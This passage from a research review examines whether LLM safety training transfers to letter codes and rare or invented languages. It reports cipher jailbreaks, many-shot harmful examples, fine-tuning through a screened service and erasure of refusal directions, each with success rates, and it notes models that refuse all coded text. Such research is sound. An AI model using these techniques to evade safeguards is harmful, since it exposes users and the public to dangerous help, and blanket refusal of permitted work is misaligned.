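A zero prior would also cause problems if it extended to harmless tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) shows mathematically that a model learns a task from examples more slowly the further the task is from the bulk of its prior, and that if the task's prior is exactly zero, the model's error no longer falls to zero as it sees more examples. A model that can learn an invented code from examples needs a prior broad enough to include tasks it has rarely or never seen. Developers would have to remove bad conduct from that prior without narrowing the rest of it.

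The other option is to stop the context from shifting the model's belief. The training that flattened the power law in a small Llama model may have done this, since a model that has seen many bad runs end in a proper answer has less reason to treat a bad run as a sign of what comes next. In the power law, this would move *p*/*q* towards 1. A lower prior alone could not produce that shift, because it is a change in how the model interprets evidence.

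Wolf and colleagues also recommend controlling a model's internal activations while it runs, since their proof applies only if nothing but the prompt can influence the model after training. Whether this avoids the problem depends on how it affects the model's beliefs.

### Later tests of the account

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested exactly this. Steering means adding a direction associated with some trait to a model's activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 examples of answers from five personas, three of them harmful, and steered it towards or away from each persona at the same time. Their formula for the log-odds on a persona is

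log-odds = *b* + *am* + *gN*<sup>1−*d*</sup>

where *b* is the log of the prior odds, *m* is the strength of the steering, *N* is the number of examples, and *a* and *g* set the size of each effect. The exponent lets examples count for less as they accumulate. When the researchers predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results. They could also predict how many examples it would take for the persona to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

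Steering thus worked like a change to the prior. A fixed amount of steering delays the effect of bad examples, but enough further examples still overcome it. This weakens Wolf and colleagues' suggestion, at least for steering that does not grow stronger as the prompt gets worse.

Because each additional example adds less evidence, lowering the prior through safety training also protects much more than the simple law implies. In the invented example, if evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples (*d* = 0.5), the even-odds point is 4 examples with a prior of 0.1 and about 158 with a prior of one in a million. Many context windows still have room for 158 short examples.

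This formula describes average behaviour and assumes only two possible characters. It has been tested only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and steering had no clear effect on some other models. These tests are still better evidence than the original curve-fitting, because they involved intervening on the model and predicting what would happen.

In the original fits, a Bayesian law and its rivals performed about equally well. Across seven instruction-tuned models with up to 405 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues found an average error of 0.163 for their law, 0.160 for an ordinary S-shaped curve and 0.168 for a power law. In the small networks, their law best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. When they used the first 10%, the power law was more accurate for the three largest networks. They say only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how models behave.

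Assuming identical examples also prevents the law from explaining why a refusal's position matters, because multiplying odds gives the same answer in any order. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models weight evidence by its position. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the best-known proof that in-context learning can be Bayesian, which also used hidden Markov models, doesn't extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language.

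Direct tests of belief updating have had mixed results. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested models on predicting coin flips and found that most errors came from poor priors rather than poor updating. But when Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify invented proteins from a series of experiments, those that could not reason before answering ended up assigning the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning switched on, Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal. The models in that task knew the relevant probabilities and had to calculate from them. The task did not test whether a model treats bad examples as evidence about its own character, and a reasoning model might decide to ignore such examples.

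Evidence from inside models gives some support to the idea that training leaves knowledge in place. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's activations associated with character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after all its later training. Most of the suppression of these traits happened during DPO. This fits the distinction between a model's prior and its knowledge quite well, although in-context examples may not easily activate a direction that researchers can still use to steer the model.

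Studies of factual disagreement suggest that tuning also changes how much weight a model gives to its context. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), instruction-tuned models rejected a brief false statement in the prompt much more often than base models did, but both kinds accepted the falsehood at least 88% of the time when a coherent passage supported it. This pattern could arise because tuning lowers the prior for the falsehood, which strong evidence can still overcome, or because it teaches the model to discount bare assertions. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that most base models followed contradictory context at least as readily as their tuned versions, but tuned Qwen3 8B followed it 18.1% more than its base model. The link between a strong prior and resistance to evidence is also uncertain. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments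 in which contrary evidence overrode a rule more easily when the model had seen more of that rule in training.

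## A letter code taught in the prompt

If an unfamiliar code alone can stop a model's values from taking effect, the model should give some harmful answers in the code even when it has seen only harmless examples. Li and colleagues ran this test in 2026, along with several others in which the model also saw bad examples.

The approach goes back to Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023). In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, they used a framework called CipherChat to write to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in existing codes such as Morse. With ASCII, the numbers computers use for characters, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 72.1% of English requests on average, and the weaker GPT-3.5 to 23.7%. They concluded that more powerful models were less safe in code, but much of the difference came from how well each model could read the code. On requests about crime, the rates were 68.3% and 37.2%, but only 48% of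 GPT-3.5's answers in a sample made sense, compared with all of GPT-4's. Among answers that made sense, GPT-3.5 was probably no safer. Codes based on a random rearrangement of the alphabet didn't work at all, even with more than ten examples, so researchers could not yet test a code that was new to the model.

### The code and the tests

Li and colleagues set three requirements for a code. It must be invertible, so that decoding returns the original text (except for capital letters, which they removed first). It must look unlike ordinary language, which rules out paraphrases and dialects. And it must be simple, with one fixed rule throughout, so that any change in the model's behavior comes from the text's unfamiliar appearance and not from the effort of working out the code.

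The main code replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed substitute letter. One variant substitutes a pair of letters instead, and another uses a mixture of single letters and pairs. Numerals stay unchanged, and the main code also preserves word lengths. Codes of this type are centuries old, and pretraining data surely includes many of them, so only the particular table of letters is new to the model.

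The researchers taught the code in two ways. For in-context learning, they placed the same block of about 10,000 tokens before every test question. The block contained coded requests with coded answers and no translations, so a model had to work out the table from patterns in the text, which is more of a puzzle than the third requirement suggests. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on millions of tokens of coded text. This puts the code in the model's weights, so the skill is not newly learned in the strict sense. But fine-tuning works on small open models that could not learn the code from a prompt, and researchers can look inside those models and decide exactly what the training contains.

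The tests of ordinary ability used 100 questions from each of the science, mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks. The main safety test used 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Two AI judges scored each decoded answer for harm from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a failure only if both gave it at least 3. That threshold counts some vague or incomplete answers as failures, as well as dangerous ones. A human annotator who checked 100 of GPT-4.1 mini's coded answers agreed with the automatic verdict on 96.

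### Learning the code from examples

Google's Gemini 3 Flash learned the code very well. Its accuracy in the code was the same as in English on science questions, and differed by 2.0 percentage points in mathematics and 7.3 in general knowledge. But its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% in English to 43.0% in the code. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet also did well on coded science and mathematics, and its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 12.0%. Its general knowledge score fell further than Gemini's. Li and colleagues attribute this to caution, because Claude often asked for clarification or declined to commit to an answer.

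They also sorted the answers from a single run by type. Gemini fulfilled 50% of the coded harmful requests and refused 42%, writing its refusals in the code. So the value did apply to the new skill in many cases. This result fits poorly with the simplest version of either hypothesis, since Gemini should have refused nearly all of these requests if the value attached purely to meaning, and almost none if it attached purely to familiar wording.

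The result also holds on other benchmarks and with another way of encoding text. On HarmBench, which covers a wider range of harms, Gemini's failure rate rose from 1% to 23%. On a set of requests whose harmfulness depends on accompanying context, it rose from 15% to 63%. When the researchers used a simple reordering of the text instead of letter substitution, Gemini's failure rate on AdvBench rose from 1.0% to 23.3%, while its science and mathematics scores hardly changed.

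### Separating the code from the bad examples

These prompts taught more than a code. A tenth of the block consisted of harmful requests that an assistant had fulfilled, all written in the code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the main in-context results therefore mix two effects, the change of code and the influence of bad examples. They ran a further test in which every example was harmless:

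| Model | Examples in the prompt | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% harmful | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | All harmless | 1% | 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10% harmful | 0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | All harmless | 0% | 28% |

Learning the code accounts for about 10 points of Gemini's rise, roughly a quarter of the headline figure, and the rest depended on the bad examples. Gemini's ability differed little between the two conditions. With harmless examples, it scored 83% on coded general knowledge, 99% on science and 96% on mathematics, all within 6 points of its English scores.

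The 11% figure comes from only 100 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. The rise from 1% is still unlikely to be chance. The clean test therefore supports an alignment-utility gap, but a much smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

Claude's failures rose from 12% to 28% when the bad examples were removed. That difference is too large to dismiss easily as chance, and the researchers don't explain it. Coded examples of obvious misconduct may have made Claude more suspicious of the whole exchange, in which case the harmless prompt would be the better disguise. Claude's general knowledge score fell from 90% in English to 59% in the harmless-only condition, so it had not learned the code as well as Gemini, or was more reluctant to answer in it.

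The prompt that led Gemini to fulfil 43.0% of harmful requests in the code produced a failure rate of 2.3% on requests in English. If the bad examples had led it to act as an unscrupulous assistant in general, it should have misbehaved in both. It may have learned to associate bad conduct with the code, or the examples may have had so much influence in the code because refusal was already weak there. Only about 1,000 tokens of the prompt were harmful, enough for a handful of examples, and Anil and colleagues found that five harmful examples in plain English had no effect even on the models of 2024.

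Yuan and colleagues had found a similar mixture of effects in GPT-4. When they replaced their harmful coded examples with harmless ones, the rate of unsafe answers to requests about crime fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII, but only from 55.3% to 39.7% in Morse. The harmful examples thus accounted for nearly all of the unsafe answers in ASCII but only a minor part of those in Morse.

### Models that decline the code itself

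OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant fulfilled only 1% of the coded harmful requests, even with bad examples in the prompt. It refused 26% in the code and another 70% in ordinary English, apparently abandoning the code for its usual style of refusal. Two later versions of Claude Sonnet, 4.5 and 4.6, returned an empty message marked as a refusal for every coded prompt. Li and colleagues attributed this to new filtering by Anthropic and left both models out of their results.

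They suggest that stronger filters, and having the model inspect the request before it answers, can keep the gap from showing. The evidence for filters is reasonable, but the evidence for reasoning is thin because they left Gemini and Claude on their providers' default reasoning settings and did not compare results with reasoning on and off. Those defaults didn't prevent the failures in the table. Outside researchers also see only what the whole service returns, so they can't tell whether the model recognised a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it.

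Leaving out the two newer Claude models makes the results look worse than a survey of current services would. But a system that rejects everything in a code has given up the new skill rather than extended its values to it. This may be a sensible policy for letter codes, which few people need, but developers could hardly apply it to every unfamiliar notation or tool a user brings.

### Learning the code through fine-tuning

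OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini through a service that screens for unsafe training. Li and colleagues used it to teach the model their code, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The model then scored 90% on coded science questions and 88% on coded mathematics, slightly better than in English. It gave harmful answers 74.3% of the time in the code. In English the rate rose from zero before the training to 13.3%, so some of the harmful behavior spread beyond the code.

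The experiments on Meta's Llama 3 8B are cleaner, because they varied the share of harmful examples and kept everything else the same:

| Harmful share of training examples | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 61.3% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 79.7% |

With harmless training alone, the model's accuracy in the code was within 3 points of its accuracy in English on all three tests of ability, but its harmful answers were nearly 39 points more frequent. Learning the code therefore accounts for most of the gap here and the bad examples for the rest, whereas for Gemini the bad examples accounted for most of it. This may be because fine-tuning is a much stronger intervention than a prompt, or because Llama 3 8B is a weaker model whose values were already less robust.

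Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training in general, which could also explain the result. The rate of 1.7% in English makes that unlikely, and a further experiment makes it more so. The researchers added examples of the model refusing harmful requests to the training data. Refusals in English left the rate of harmful answers in the code at 38.3%, while the same refusals written in the code lowered it to 8.3%, with no loss of ability. The model could evidently learn to refuse in the code, but not from examples in English.

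Harmful requests also differ from exam questions in length, style and subject. To allow for this, the researchers rewrote the 100 AdvBench requests as harmless ones of similar form and topic. The version of Llama trained with 10% harmful examples fulfilled 91.7% of these in English and 87.3% in the code. It still failed on 67.7% of the original requests in the code, so difficulty with open-ended writing in the code does not explain those failures.

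Other models mostly followed the same pattern, though these runs also all used 10% harmful examples. Llama 3 70B went from 2% harmful answers in English to 63% in the code, and Google's Gemma 4 31B went from 11% to 67%, with no ability test score changing by more than 4 points. The larger models did no better than the small ones. Mistral 7B showed no gap between English and the code, but only because it already gave harmful answers to 80.3% of requests in English.

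The gap was smallest in longer conversations. On a benchmark of three-turn exchanges, the Llama model trained only on harmless text failed 12.67% of the time in English and 15.33% in the code. Even with 20% harmful training data, the gap was only 11 points. Li and colleagues stress that the direction is the same. But a gap of under 3 points is much smaller than one of 39, which suggests that the single-request tests may overstate how badly a model would behave in extended use.

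In a one-by-one check of the harmless-only model's coded answers, 41% fulfilled the request, 10% refused it and 49% were unclear. So a model that fails to refuse often doesn't help much either. The rate of clear refusals is arguably more informative, since the same model refused almost everything in English.

### Flattery and stereotypes

Because refusal could have been a special case, Li and colleagues tested two other values, on Gemini taught through examples and on GPT-4.1 mini taught through fine-tuning.

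In the flattery test, a user expresses a view and then asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. The model fails if it sides with the user against the benchmark's answer. In the stereotyping test, the model reads a short passage about two people, such as a janitor and a professor, and is asked which of them did better at school. The passage doesn't contain this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and the model fails if it picks the person the stereotype favours.

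| | English | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| Flattery, GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0% | 70.3% |
| Stereotyping, Gemini 3 Flash | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| Stereotyping, GPT-4.1 mini | 7.3% | 28.7% |

Poor reading could produce some of these failures. A model that lost track of the passage and guessed among three answers would choose the stereotype about a third of the time, which is not far above GPT-4.1 mini's rate in the code. This explanation is less convincing for Gemini, which scored as well on science questions in the code as in English. It doesn't explain the flattery results at all, because guessing between agreement and disagreement would move the rate towards 50%, and both models moved away from 50%.

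These results matter for the wider question because the tests don't depend on a filter or refusal mechanism. To answer correctly, the model only has to keep applying a standard of honesty or fairness in an unfamiliar notation. However, 10% of the examples both models had seen were again harmful. Those examples showed an assistant fulfilling harmful requests, not flattering anyone, but Liu and colleagues found that bad examples on one topic can affect a model's behavior on others. Without a version of these two tests that uses only harmless examples, it is hard to say how much of the change comes from the code itself. Both models also sided with the user more than half the time in English, so English is a weak baseline for measuring flattery.

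### When the model can no longer read the code

If a model does harm in a code because it understands the code, then making the text harder to read should reduce the harm. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B by corrupting the coded text. They deleted characters, replaced them with wrong ones or inserted extra ones, at rates from 5% to 40%. The table gives the model's accuracy on coded science questions, followed by its rate of harmful answers in the code:

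| Corruption rate | Deleted characters | Replaced characters | Inserted characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% / 68% | 72% / 68% | 72% / 68% |
| 10% | 34% / 54% | 29% / 53% | 33% / 67% |
| 20% | 5% / 18% | 5% / 30% | 3% / 61% |
| 40% | 0% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 36% |

With deletions and replacements, the harmful answers eventually disappeared along with the ability, as expected if harm depends on understanding, but they declined more slowly than the ability did. At 10% corruption, the model had lost more than half its accuracy in science but only about a fifth of its harmful answers.

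Insertions were the exception. At the highest rate, the model could answer almost no exam questions but still gave harmful answers to 36% of requests. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exam questions require precise reading followed by recall or calculation, while a model can often act on an instruction if it gets the gist. Insertion also keeps all the original letters in order, so more of the gist survives than when letters are missing or wrong.

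They checked this by hand, with 30% insertions. Of 100 harmful requests, 37 received a coherent and specific answer and 7 a partly relevant one. The rest received irrelevant answers or gibberish. Of 100 matching harmless requests, 28 received a coherent answer and 12 a partly relevant one. So the model was still following instructions, and the judges had not simply mistaken nonsense for harm. It followed harmful instructions about as often as harmless ones, so its trained values did very little to prevent harmful answers.

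A model can score zero on exam questions that rely on a newly learned skill and still understand enough to do harm, so a low score doesn't guarantee safety. Harmless open-ended requests, matched to the harmful ones, are a better measure of what the model can do.

### Translation or shallow mapping

Failure rates alone can't show whether a model translates coded requests internally or learns only a shallow mapping.

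In most of the fine-tuning, answers to harmless requests began by restating the request in plain English, but answers to harmful requests did not. To test whether this difference caused the gap, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on harmless examples again, in two matched formats. When the model never restated the request, it gave harmful answers in the code 41.3% of the time, about the same as before. When it always restated the request first, the rate fell to 14.3%. For Gemma 7B, restating the request cut the rate to 20.7%, close to its 17.7% in English.

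The model could apply its values to a request written in code if the English words appeared in the text before it answered. This is evidence that learning the code had not damaged those values. It also suggests that the model's internal reading of the code, though good enough for science questions, was much less effective than written English for recognising harm.

Fine-tuning had left the Llama models' original weights unchanged and trained a small addition to each of the 32 layers, so the researchers could test the effect of switching off the additions in some layers. With those in the first eight layers off, the model's success at decoding fell from 85.3% to 2.3% and its accuracy on coded tasks from 57.0% to zero, while its accuracy in English was unaffected. With those in the last eight off, it still decoded 74.3% of the time, but its accuracy on coded tasks fell to 36.0%. The early layers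 seem to translate the code, and later layers seem to work on the result. However, the training had explicitly taught the model to write out translations, so the finding may not hold for a model that learned the code another way.

Next they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell harmful from harmless requests in English, then applied it to coded requests without retraining. They scored it by how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. In the middle layers it scored about 99% on English requests and about 80% on coded ones. In the early layers it did no better than chance on coded requests. The model's activations therefore partly distinguish harmful from harmless requests in code, but in later layers and less clearly than in English. Wang and colleagues saw the same weakness in languages other than English.

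Finally, they took activations from the English version of each harmful request and copied them into the model as it processed the coded version. In the model trained only on harmless text, harmful answers fell from 52% to 2%. In the model trained with 10% harmful examples, they fell from 68% to 8%. This is good evidence that both models' refusal mechanisms still worked but the coded requests had not triggered them. It is weaker evidence about what the coded requests failed to convey, because the copied activations carried the whole English request and not just its harmfulness. Copying activations from a harmless English request would be a useful control. If that also stopped the harmful answers, the cause might be the disruption itself.

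For fine-tuned models, the evidence favours translation with a weakened signal of harm, because a completely shallow mapping would give the classifier nothing to detect. Gemini is much harder to assess because outsiders can't inspect its activations. Li and colleagues found that only about 20% of the words in its decoded answers also appeared in the request, so it was not just repeating the user's words, but this rules out only the crudest kind of mapping.

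Research on simpler tasks gives some idea of how open models represent meanings learned from a prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged common words such as "apple" and "bird" on an invisible grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list made by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one. Once the list was long enough, the model's average activations for the words formed a matching grid, with neighbouring words close together. The change came fairly suddenly, shortly before the model became good at predicting a valid next word.

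When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled circle, however, the usual order from Monday to Sunday still dominated the activations. The scrambled order was present in weaker directions, yet the model did well at the task. If codes work similarly, a model could use the learned meaning of a coded word to answer, while a refusal mechanism that responds mainly to stronger, older patterns failed to detect it. That fits the letter code results, but nobody has shown that codes work this way, and predicting the next word on a grid is very different from understanding a request.

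ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* repeats the experiment and offers a simpler explanation. Induction heads can solve the task by predicting a word that has followed the current one before, since any such word is a neighbour. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to about 40% but left the grid in place. The grid seems to come from other components, which blend each word's activations with those of the word before it. Applying this blending once to random vectors was enough to produce a grid. The grid may therefore be a by-product of how the model solves the task, not a map that it uses, although this account doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear.

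Gemini must be doing more with the letter code than this kind of copying, because its prompt contained no translations to copy and it solved new word problems in the code almost as well as in English. But the objection is a good reason not to assume that a model can use what a tidy pattern in its activations represents.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on four open models. The models could continue a walk across the grid, but did badly when asked for the next word after a break between the user's message and their own reply. The grid was equally clear in their activations in both cases. They also struggled to apply rules such as "move two places down", with at best about 40% accuracy on the smaller grid. When the prompt explicitly gave each word's position, some models scored above 75%. Reasoning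 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled words arranged in a line much better, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that the model contains the information but does not use it to answer. A model could fail to recognise harm in a coded request for the same reason, if it can use the request's meaning for one purpose but not another. The comparison is limited because their models failed at ordinary tasks, whereas Gemini did ordinary tasks well in the code and failed mainly on conduct. Still, spelling out the positions helped their models much as writing the request in English helped Llama to refuse. A model that reasons before answering could do this for itself by translating the request in its reasoning and then judging the translation.

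## Languages with little or no safety training

A language with its own words and grammar is a harder test than a letter code, which only respells English, because the model has to connect unfamiliar words to their meanings. A language counts as a newly learned skill only if the model knew nothing of it before reading a grammar and a word list in its prompt. Most of the evidence instead concerns languages that are rare in training data, which the model already knows a little but in which it has seen few or no refusals.

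### Learning a language from the prompt

The best-known test uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts apart from one linguist's grammar book. Since 2023, researchers have put the book in a model's prompt and asked the model to translate between Kalamang and English. *SIEVE* (2026) describes a version with about 50,000 tokens of grammar and vocabulary and about 375 sentence pairs. Petty, Goe and Linzen (*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, 2026) recount that early models did reasonably well, but not as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. The models benefited much more from the example sentences than from the grammatical explanations.

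Small models are poor at translating a language they have only seen in the prompt. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave Qwen3 4B dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages chosen to suit each sentence. Its translations into Kalamang scored 0.26 on chrF, which measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained the model on other languages with the same kind of prompt, rewarding it for higher chrF scores. Its Kalamang score rose to 0.35, and its average over five languages unrelated to the training ones rose from 0.18 to 0.27. When they trained it to imitate correct translations instead, that average fell to 0.09. The model seems to have learned to use its prompt when trained with rewards, but to have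 mostly learned the training languages when trained by imitation.

Overlap scores can overstate a translation's quality, so Petty and colleagues invented pairs of languages and counted only exact matches. The made-up vocabulary also ensured that no model had seen the languages before. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when the grammar was small and the sentences were short. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need, and it also fell for sentences of more than 20 words. The model often chose the wrong word from the right language, left a word untranslated or omitted one.

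*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 existing constructed languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. Most of its experiments measured what models already knew or could learn through fine-tuning. When translating into English, open models evidently relied on familiar-looking words, since they averaged 35.2 out of 100 on a metric related to chrF for languages that borrow their words from natural ones, but 14.5 for languages with invented vocabularies.

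In one experiment, adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised the score of Qwen3.5 9B on languages with invented vocabularies by an average of 9.8 points. Fine-tuning the same model on about a million tokens each of Quenya (one of Tolkien's Elvish languages) and Klingon raised its scores by an average of 50.2 points. This suggests that a word list helps much less than training, at least in a model of this size.

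These studies measured only translation. There seem to be no published tests of refusal, honesty or fairness in a language learned in context, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of codes and rare languages.

### Refusal in rare languages

Wang and colleagues found that the refusal signal points in nearly the same direction across languages, but Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language they tested. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on Qwen2.5 14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The last column of the table shows how cleanly the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests, with higher scores meaning better separation:

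| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

When Ivanova added the English refusal signal to the model's activations, the rate fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So the signal also works in Bashkir and Tajik, but much less reliably.

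Ivanova concludes that signals extracted from Bashkir and Tajik have no reliable effect on any language, but the figures are less clear-cut. Removing the Tajik signal raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, which is hard to explain unless the languages share some of the same mechanism.

*LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, suggests that safety training ties refusal to sequences of English tokens, which rare languages match poorly. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet, so a model may treat it somewhat like an encoded version of a better-known language. Ivanova did not test Persian, so it is unclear how much the alphabet contributed. The study also covered only one model and relied on machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of related languages.

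### Safety pathways that languages share

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that refusals in different languages share. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Nepali and Swahili.

For each language, they scored every neuron by how much it contributed to refusing 802 harmful requests. They kept the top 3% in each layer, except any that also ranked in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary requests. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if their activity was more closely associated on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, or if altering the first changed the second more than altering random neurons did. These links formed pathways, and a pathway counted as shared if it appeared in both English and the other language.

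To test whether the shared pathways mattered, the researchers disabled them by setting their neurons to values typical of ordinary requests. On translated AdvBench requests, harmful answers rose from 31% to 53% for Llama and from 33% to 92% for Qwen. Disabling the same number of random pathways changed almost nothing. Disabling all of a language's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised Qwen's rate less, to 83%. The pathways clearly affect refusal, but their effects aren't additive.

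Next, the researchers trained the models to refuse harmful requests in English and in translation, changing only the weights tied to the English safety pathways. These weights made up less than 1% of each model. Llama's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali and from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili. On MultiJail, another multilingual set of harmful requests, the Bengali rate fell from 49.5% to 10.8%. Llama's scores on multilingual tests of mathematics and knowledge changed by less than half a point.

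The choice of pathways mattered less than these results suggest, at least for Llama. Averaged over 12 languages, training the chosen pathways cut its harmful answers on AdvBench from 20.9% to 0.9%, and training random ones cut them to 1.6%, so most of the improvement came from the training examples. The chosen pathways had a much clearer advantage for Qwen on MultiJail, where 8.3% of answers were harmful after training them, compared with 26.9% after training random ones.

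Miao and colleagues also trained Gemma on examples that left out one language, then tested it in that language. Averaged over five languages, the rate of harmful answers fell from 3.7% to 0.7% on AdvBench and from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. The MultiJail rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

Training in English alone helped Gemma too, cutting its average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9% across five languages, including English. It worked much less well for Qwen, which still gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% after training in several languages.

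Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that refusals in English barely helped Llama 3 8B refuse in a letter code. One likely reason for the difference is that pretraining had already connected Bengali and Nepali words to concepts that Gemma also uses in English. Gemma's pretraining had included the languages left out of this extra training, and Google's own safety training may have included them too.

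### Answers that only look safe

In a language it barely knows, a model may give few harmful answers because it gives few useful ones. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that helps to distinguish such a model from one that refuses harmful requests. The dataset covers English and ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Twi and Wolof. For each African language, the researchers generated about 500 scenarios set in countries where people speak it, and wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario with the help of an AI model. Native speakers checked the machine translations and labelled the requests.

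An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rated models' answers separately for safety and for language quality. Human reviewers in three of the languages agreed with at least 87% of its classifications. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
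| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 53.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The judge also distinguished proper refusals from "incidental non-assistance", in which a model fails to help only because its answer is incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. Such failures were common in the African languages, and a test that counted only harmful answers would have recorded them as safe. The safety score avoids that mistake, but it also depends on how well a model handles harmless requests, so Llama's 32.2 doesn't mean that it gave harmful answers two-thirds of the time.

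GPT-5.6 Luna scored 2 points lower for safety in other languages than in English, and 13 points lower for language quality. This is encouraging because its values carried over better than its fluency. However, OpenAI may have included these languages in its safety training.

A model that can recognise harm in a language may still respond badly. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6 out of 100 when labelling requests as safe or unsafe, but its own answers in those languages scored 55.1 for safety. The scales differ, and poor writing probably explains part of the gap, but testing recognition alone would have made the model look much safer than it was.

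Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, found a similar problem when four small models read a relevant web page and then had to answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. Of the harmless answers they sampled and audited, only 40.0% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model cited trouble with the language or wrote something unusable.

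Translating the requests had opposite effects on weak and strong models. Nawal and colleagues compared languages on requests for which each model had agreed to read the page in English. Harmful answers from the small models fell from 69% in English to between 53% and 67% in other languages, partly because these models understood less. Harmful answers from four commercial models rose from 45% to between 66% and 84%.

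Counting refusals can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating compliance. Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even nonsense. In Belarusian, the model did not refuse about 24% of harmful requests, but a separate measure of successful attacks gave 16%. The difference may well be larger in Bashkir and Tajik, so the rates of around 90% there probably overstate how much real help the model gave.

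### What to expect from a language learned minutes ago

Concepts shared across languages are a good reason to expect some transfer of safety training. Extra safety training in some languages improved refusal in others, and disabling the pathways these languages share with English weakened refusal. A model wouldn't need to learn separate values for a new language if its words activated the same concepts of harm.

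The link between the new words and those concepts is the weak point. Jeong and colleagues found that a model's internal representations of constructed words grew more similar to those of their English meanings as fine-tuning continued. A model that learns the words only from a prompt has to form any such link from that prompt alone. The results for Bashkir and Tajik suggest that even when a model has had some exposure to a language in pretraining, the link can be too weak to trigger refusal reliably.

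Safety training may still carry over better to a language learned from a dictionary than to a code learned from coded text alone. The dictionary puts English meanings in the prompt, and a model that reasons before answering can write out a full translation. Writing out the translation made harmful answers much rarer in Li and colleagues' letter code. A model that answered directly in the new language would probably refuse harmful requests less reliably than in English once it understood the language well enough to give useful answers. The risk would be greatest when a strong model learns a language with a small, clear grammar, because Petty and colleagues found nearly perfect translation in those cases.

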